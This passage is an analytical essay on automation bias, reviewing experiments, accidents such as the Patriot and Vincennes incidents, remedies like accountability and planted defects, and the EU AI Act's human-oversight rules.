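*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses wording closer to the argument's, because it presented every adviser as a member of the participant's team. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. The study compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had been to university, from an earlier survey in nine countries.

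Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

| Share of answers changed | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
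| Overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. They responded to how well tested the adviser was, but not significantly to whether it was a person or an AI. The younger members of the public did not respond significantly to either. Elsewhere, the paper gives higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, without explaining the discrepancy, but the cadets' rate is well below the public's in both sets of figures.

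Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, but these percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

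Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that ignoring good advice was much more common than following bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet. The 44.4% therefore probably includes many cadets who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed.

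Attitudes may also explain less of the difference between the groups than it seems. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjusted estimates allow for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools became much more familiar in between.

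The experiment can't test for favouritism because it called every adviser a team member, so there was no outsider to compare with. It can't test for loafing either, because participants gave their first answer before they knew whether any advice would arrive, and everyone expected a team. The experiment suggests that cadets change their minds about as often for a machine teammate as for a human one, at least when they know how well each has been tested.

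The earlier survey, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave the same task to 9,000 adults. In the full sample, the type of adviser and the amount of testing both made a significant difference, and people were especially likely to switch when the adviser was well tested. The smaller sample may therefore partly explain why no effect appeared among the 702 younger people.

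Horowitz and Kahn also found that, as people's background in AI increased, automation bias followed a curve instead of simply falling. The curve resembled the one in research on overconfident beginners, who learn a little and think they know a lot. Its expert end is hard to study in a general survey, and only 25 of the 9,000 people in this one answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

### Accidents in which the check failed

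Wrong answers in a survey about aircraft don't kill anyone, but CSET's report on automation bias, which Kahn also co-wrote, describes several accidents in which people died. Accident reports have no standard of comparison, because nobody counts the times an operator stopped a machine from making a mistake. But they can show what went wrong in more detail than an average can.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Patriot can fire on its own unless someone stops it, or it can select targets and wait for an operator to approve the attack. In some of the incidents it was in the second mode, and the operator approved an attack on a wrongly identified target.

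A human in the loop could therefore have prevented the mistake but didn't. CSET quotes a researcher who called such a system, when operated by badly trained staff, "de facto a fully automated system". This supports the weak form of the argument but not the strong one, since the machine would presumably have fired without an operator too.

CSET blames the Army's instructions and training more than the operators. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, partly because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Training relied on rote drills, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. An operator who has learned to trust the system and act fast is following orders, and it is hard to describe that as loafing or as loyalty to a teammate.

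The US Navy took nearly the opposite approach with AEGIS, a similar system for defending ships. It assigned several sailors to identify aircraft and taught them that parts of the equipment could fail. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes nevertheless shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The crew had reported a descending military aircraft, although AEGIS had correctly identified it as civilian and climbing.

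Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected the correct output. CSET says, more cautiously, that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before, so the crew had reasons to expect an attack. On either account, the crew and the machine together did worse than the machine's reading alone would have done, because the crew trusted it too little rather than too much.

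The Navy sometimes keeps people from interfering with automated systems. According to Perry World House, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the right angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still watch the launch closely.

A driver using Tesla's Autopilot has a similar duty to watch, but much less training. In the first fatal Autopilot crash in the United States, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several warnings to hold the wheel. US safety regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part.

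Shared responsibility does not obviously explain these crashes, because the driver had as much to lose as anyone and was not in a group where a lack of effort could go unnoticed. A driver might still feel dispensable after hundreds of safe miles, as the collective effort model would predict, but boredom or overestimating the car's abilities would explain what the film shows just as well.

The case in CSET's report that comes closest to favouritism involves accounting software rather than AI. The UK Post Office used faulty software that showed money missing from its branches, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. People in authority found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was wrong. They may have favoured the organisation's own system over the people who ran its branches. But CSET attributes the mistake partly to a belief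 that such systems are infallible, and someone who believes that will trust any computer, not just their own organisation's.

Newer military systems leave fewer people to do the checking. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with about twenty people to match the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States has also used Maven extensively in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

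During that war, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so we cannot yet say whether anyone checked the target or, if they did, what they saw.

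## Measures that restore checking

Recording who approved what would probably have helped little with the Patriot crews in Iraq, whose guidance favoured automatic fire, or at the software company, which had three times as many changes to review. It might help more with an inspector who has stopped looking closely because the robot usually finds the defect. Managers therefore need some idea of why checking got worse before they choose a remedy. Several obvious remedies have failed when researchers tested them.

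### Adding another person

Skitka tested the effect of adding a second crew member, using 144 students and the same kind of flight simulation as the monitoring-aid experiment. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid gave no alert for six events and gave six wrong instructions.

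On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six silent events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If two people each missed 31% of the silent events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 of the six.

The missing benefit could be due to loafing, but the arithmetic also competed for the co-pilot's attention, and the experimenters did not measure how often each person looked at the instruments. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured how often each person checked. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant and could check each of the automation's 144 diagnoses by clicking on two readings. People who worked alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, and people who thought a partner shared the job checked 85. Together, the two partners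 covered 125, not significantly more than one person working alone. Two people as careful as the solo group would have covered about 137.

The two groups reported similar levels of motivation, so a manager who relied on their answers would have missed the difference. Adding still more people might make things worse. The same paper cites a calculation by Sagan in which each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews do worse.

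Personal feedback seems to reduce social loafing. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, told some of their 46 participants that the experimenters would track each person's monitoring and report it back. These participants loafed less than those who only had a partner.

In 2018, Cymek tested the idea again in the two experiments of *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. People working in pairs who expected only a joint evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as carefully as people working alone, and these pairs did better than individuals. This fits the theory that people try less when nobody can identify their contribution.

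In all of these experiments, people shared the checking with a human partner. On an inspection line, the inspector's marks are already easy to tell apart from the robot's, so feedback may add less there, unless nobody reads the log.

### Talking before deciding

Groups might also resist a machine's mistakes better by discussing them. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated chatbot. The chatbot answered 13 correctly, including the first nine, which were meant to build trust.

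All the students first answered privately. Some then worked alone with the chatbot, and others in groups of four. Some groups agreed on an answer before they saw the chatbot's, while others saw it before they talked. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Private answers combined | After discussion, before AI advice | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that talked first | 50% | 58% | 75% |
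| Groups that saw the AI first | 58% | – | 79% |
| Individuals with the AI | – | – | 69% |
| AI alone | – | – | 68% |

Groups were less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one. The groups that talked first were the least likely to do this, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. They scored no higher than the groups that saw the chatbot's advice first. That may be partly because they had only one minute to consider the advice, while the other groups had two minutes to discuss it.

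The study is too small to settle which order is better. The paper reports six groups, although its averages imply seven, and the groups' lead over the AI alone was not statistically significant. The study does show why relying less on a machine is a poor goal in itself. Inspectors need to reject the robot's wrong verdicts, but a group that has already decided may reject the right ones too.

### Teaching people about the errors

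Skitka's crew experiment also compared three kinds of training. One group of students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map. A second group learned that they had to check them. A third group also had to check every instruction, and learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction from the aid.

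| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Learned about both errors, and must verify | 2.59 |

Only the fullest training made a significant difference. The "Verify" prompt had no effect, perhaps because people soon stop noticing a word that appears beside every instruction. Even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and no form of training reduced omission errors. Skitka et al. (2000) reported the same pattern in the journal version, *Automation bias and errors*.

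A trained person can question a wrong instruction, but when the aid gives no instruction, nothing on the screen reminds them of their training, and they have to keep searching all the time. If the same is true on the inspection line, a course on automation bias would help inspectors remove the robot's false marks but would do little to help them find the scratches it never marked. Those missed scratches are the more dangerous errors if the robot misses defects without warning on a new kind of board.

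### Making people accountable

Accountability can mean that somebody will examine a person's work, or that the person feels answerable for it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the first kind with students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). The students showed less automation bias when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

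Accountability also helped in a simulated combat task with 52 students, described in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

The results with professional pilots were different. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. Imposing accountability on the pilots did not significantly change their performance. But the pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

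The experimenters did not decide which pilots would feel accountable, so those who did may already have been more careful. The finding therefore does not show that companies should cultivate the feeling. If half of the pilots were careful by habit, checked the automation 80% of the time and said they felt accountable, while the other half checked it 40% of the time and did not say so, the first half would check twice as often even if the feeling had no effect on anyone. This would also explain why telling pilots that they were accountable changed nothing.

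Pilots may also have reported feeling accountable because they had just double-checked everything. They tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had not been there, so their accounts of their own decisions were not very reliable.

Perhaps imposed accountability did little because professional pilots already feel answerable for their flying, whereas students in a laboratory have little at stake. A reminder of responsibility may also be too weak. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of AI-assisted hiring in which stressing that users were responsible for the final decision did not help. In the experiments on pairs, participants were told that they would each learn how well they had done, which is more concrete than a reminder.

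### Changing the task

Airport security uses planted errors to keep screeners alert. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. A factory could likewise add boards with known, unmarked defects to the line and remove them before shipping. The inspector would then find defects more often and have a reason to keep looking.

Planted defects also measure directly how well a person is checking, which a log of mouse movements cannot do, but a reliable measurement needs many of them. An inspector who catches 66% of the defects a machine misses could easily find two out of five planted ones, or all five. With 100 planted defects, the same inspector would usually find between 57 and 75.

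Some indirect evidence suggests that planting errors would help. People did not over-rely on a flight monitor whose reliability kept changing, and programmers fixed more hidden defects straight after a visible failure, though the extra care soon wore off. If it wears off as quickly in inspectors, defects would have to be planted often. They would also have to be varied, because an inspector who practises on planted scratches may still overlook other kinds of damage.

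Other designs, known as "cognitive forcing", make people engage with the evidence before they can accept an answer. The simplest is to hide the robot's marks until the inspector has looked. In the trial with American doctors, however, those who diagnosed before seeing the AI's analysis scored no higher than those who saw it first. Natali and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance. *What is wrong with automation bias* (2026), a philosophy paper, proposes "reflection machines", which prompt operators to think about their decisions, and "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a recommendation.

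Requiring extra effort can backfire if it makes disagreeing with the machine harder than agreeing. In the trial reported in *Bias in the Loop*, participants who had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an AI's error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't have to. A factory creates the same imbalance if an inspector can pass a board with one click but must fill in a five-field form to reject it. Requiring a short reason for either verdict would at least make the effort similar.

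People's attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance in that trial. Sceptics found errors more reliably, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. But the researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so making inspectors more sceptical might not make them better at finding errors, and could lead them to reject good advice.

The form of the advice matters too. In the hiring study, ratings on several factors worked better than one overall score, presumably because they gave people something to compare with the application. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, describes research in which assistance that gave direct answers was associated with growing reliance. People were worse at noticing even obvious mistakes that the system made later.

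### Dividing the work

Giving each partner a separate job should reduce loafing, because nobody else will do the inspector's part. Conte and Jacobs found that a person's position in a system of duplicate checks could strengthen or obscure accountability, and that accountability improved accuracy and time spent on the task.

But dividing the work removes the second check. Suppose a batch contains 90 scratches and 10 hairline cracks, and the robot misses 5% of the scratches and 60% of the cracks. That leaves 4.5 scratches and 6 cracks for the inspector to find. An inspector who searches for everything but misses 34% of what remains, as in the circuit-board experiment, lets through about 3.6 defects. An inspector who looks only for cracks and misses 15% of them lets through 0.9 cracks and all 4.5 scratches, or 5.4 defects in total.

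On these assumptions, dividing the work is better only if the robot misses fewer than about 2% of the scratches. Dividing the work suits a machine whose weaknesses are well known and stable. With a brittle machine, a new kind of damage may fall outside both the human's and the machine's assigned checks.

### Choosing what to call the machine

Some researchers want computers to join the human group. Thomas Malone, who studies collective intelligence, suggests moving from humans in the loop to computers in the group. Shneiderman prefers "Humans in the group; computers in the loop".

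The practical case for calling a machine a "teammate" is that the word reminds designers to plan for coordination and back-up. It may also make people more willing to question the machine openly, since pairs in video calls were more critical of an AI agent that joined their discussion. Banning the word may achieve little if people respond to machines socially anyway.

Some managers checked work less well when it supposedly came from an "AI employee". That result came from a subgroup, but it suggests a risk that people will treat the machine as someone who can answer for its own mistakes.

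Most of the benefits don't depend on the inspector seeing the word "teammate". Engineers can use it in their design documents, while the inspector's screen calls the robot an "inspection aid" and names the person responsible for the board. The evidence against "teammate" is not strong, but changing a label is easy. Managers should probably worry more about pay, since shared evaluation, rather than the label, made the difference in the 1996 desert experiment. With a bonus for their own finds, inspectors' rewards would not depend only on the joint result.

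### What the EU's AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of the tendency to rely on them automatically or too much, which the Act calls "automation bias". The overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate.

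For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the law also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The experiments on pairs suggest that separate checks may not be enough on their own, because people behind partitions still loafed when they expected to be evaluated only jointly.

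Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as education and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

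One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that one standard, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still in development.

The circuit-board robot would probably fall outside Article 14, because under the amending regulation AI used only for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety does not count as a safety component. AI in machinery is also moving to separate rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to carry the high-risk requirements over into the machinery regulation, so the protection should continue there.

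Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law requires providers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but doesn't require anyone to prevent it. Yet some of the causes, such as reviewers' workloads, lie with the organisations that use the systems. Those organisations do have to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

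Enforcement will be difficult too, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased reviewer would have concluded. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. That would be useful, since the NASA results imply that awareness could reduce commission errors without reducing omission errors.

### When to remove the person or the machine

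A human check reduces errors only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. If the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the person corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly changes a share *s* of its correct answers, the check reduces errors when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*.

Suppose the robot passes 100 bad boards in every 10,000. The inspector catches 60 of them but also rejects 1% of the other 9,900, all of which are good. Total errors rise from 100 to 139. If the errors were equally costly, the factory should remove the inspector. But if a bad board costs £500 and a wrongly rejected one £5, the inspector saves £30,000 and wastes £495. The check is then worth having if the inspector's wages for those boards are less than about £29,500.

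The less experienced radiologists who rated mammograms with an AI did worse than the AI would have alone. For such a group, more training or a narrower right to overrule the machine might be better than a general review. A human check also adds little if the person has no time to judge or no information beyond the machine's output. In those cases, protection has to come from tests and limits set in advance.

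*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes Ben Green's proposal that governments replace oversight by individuals with oversight by institutions. The institutions would have to justify and evaluate an AI system and submit it to democratic review.

Removing the machine makes sense when people do better without it, as they would have in the flight simulation if the aid had failed on more than about a fifth of events. Sometimes fixing the machine is enough. BrainFacts describes a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which AI raised accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes, and the researchers adjusted the model to make it less likely to mislead people.

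A factory can also temporarily hide the robot's marks from inspectors. When a new supplier's boards arrive, inspectors could check the first few hundred on their own while the robot checks the same boards separately. If the inspectors find a kind of damage that the robot missed, the factory can stop using the robot on that supplier's boards until engineers have retrained it.
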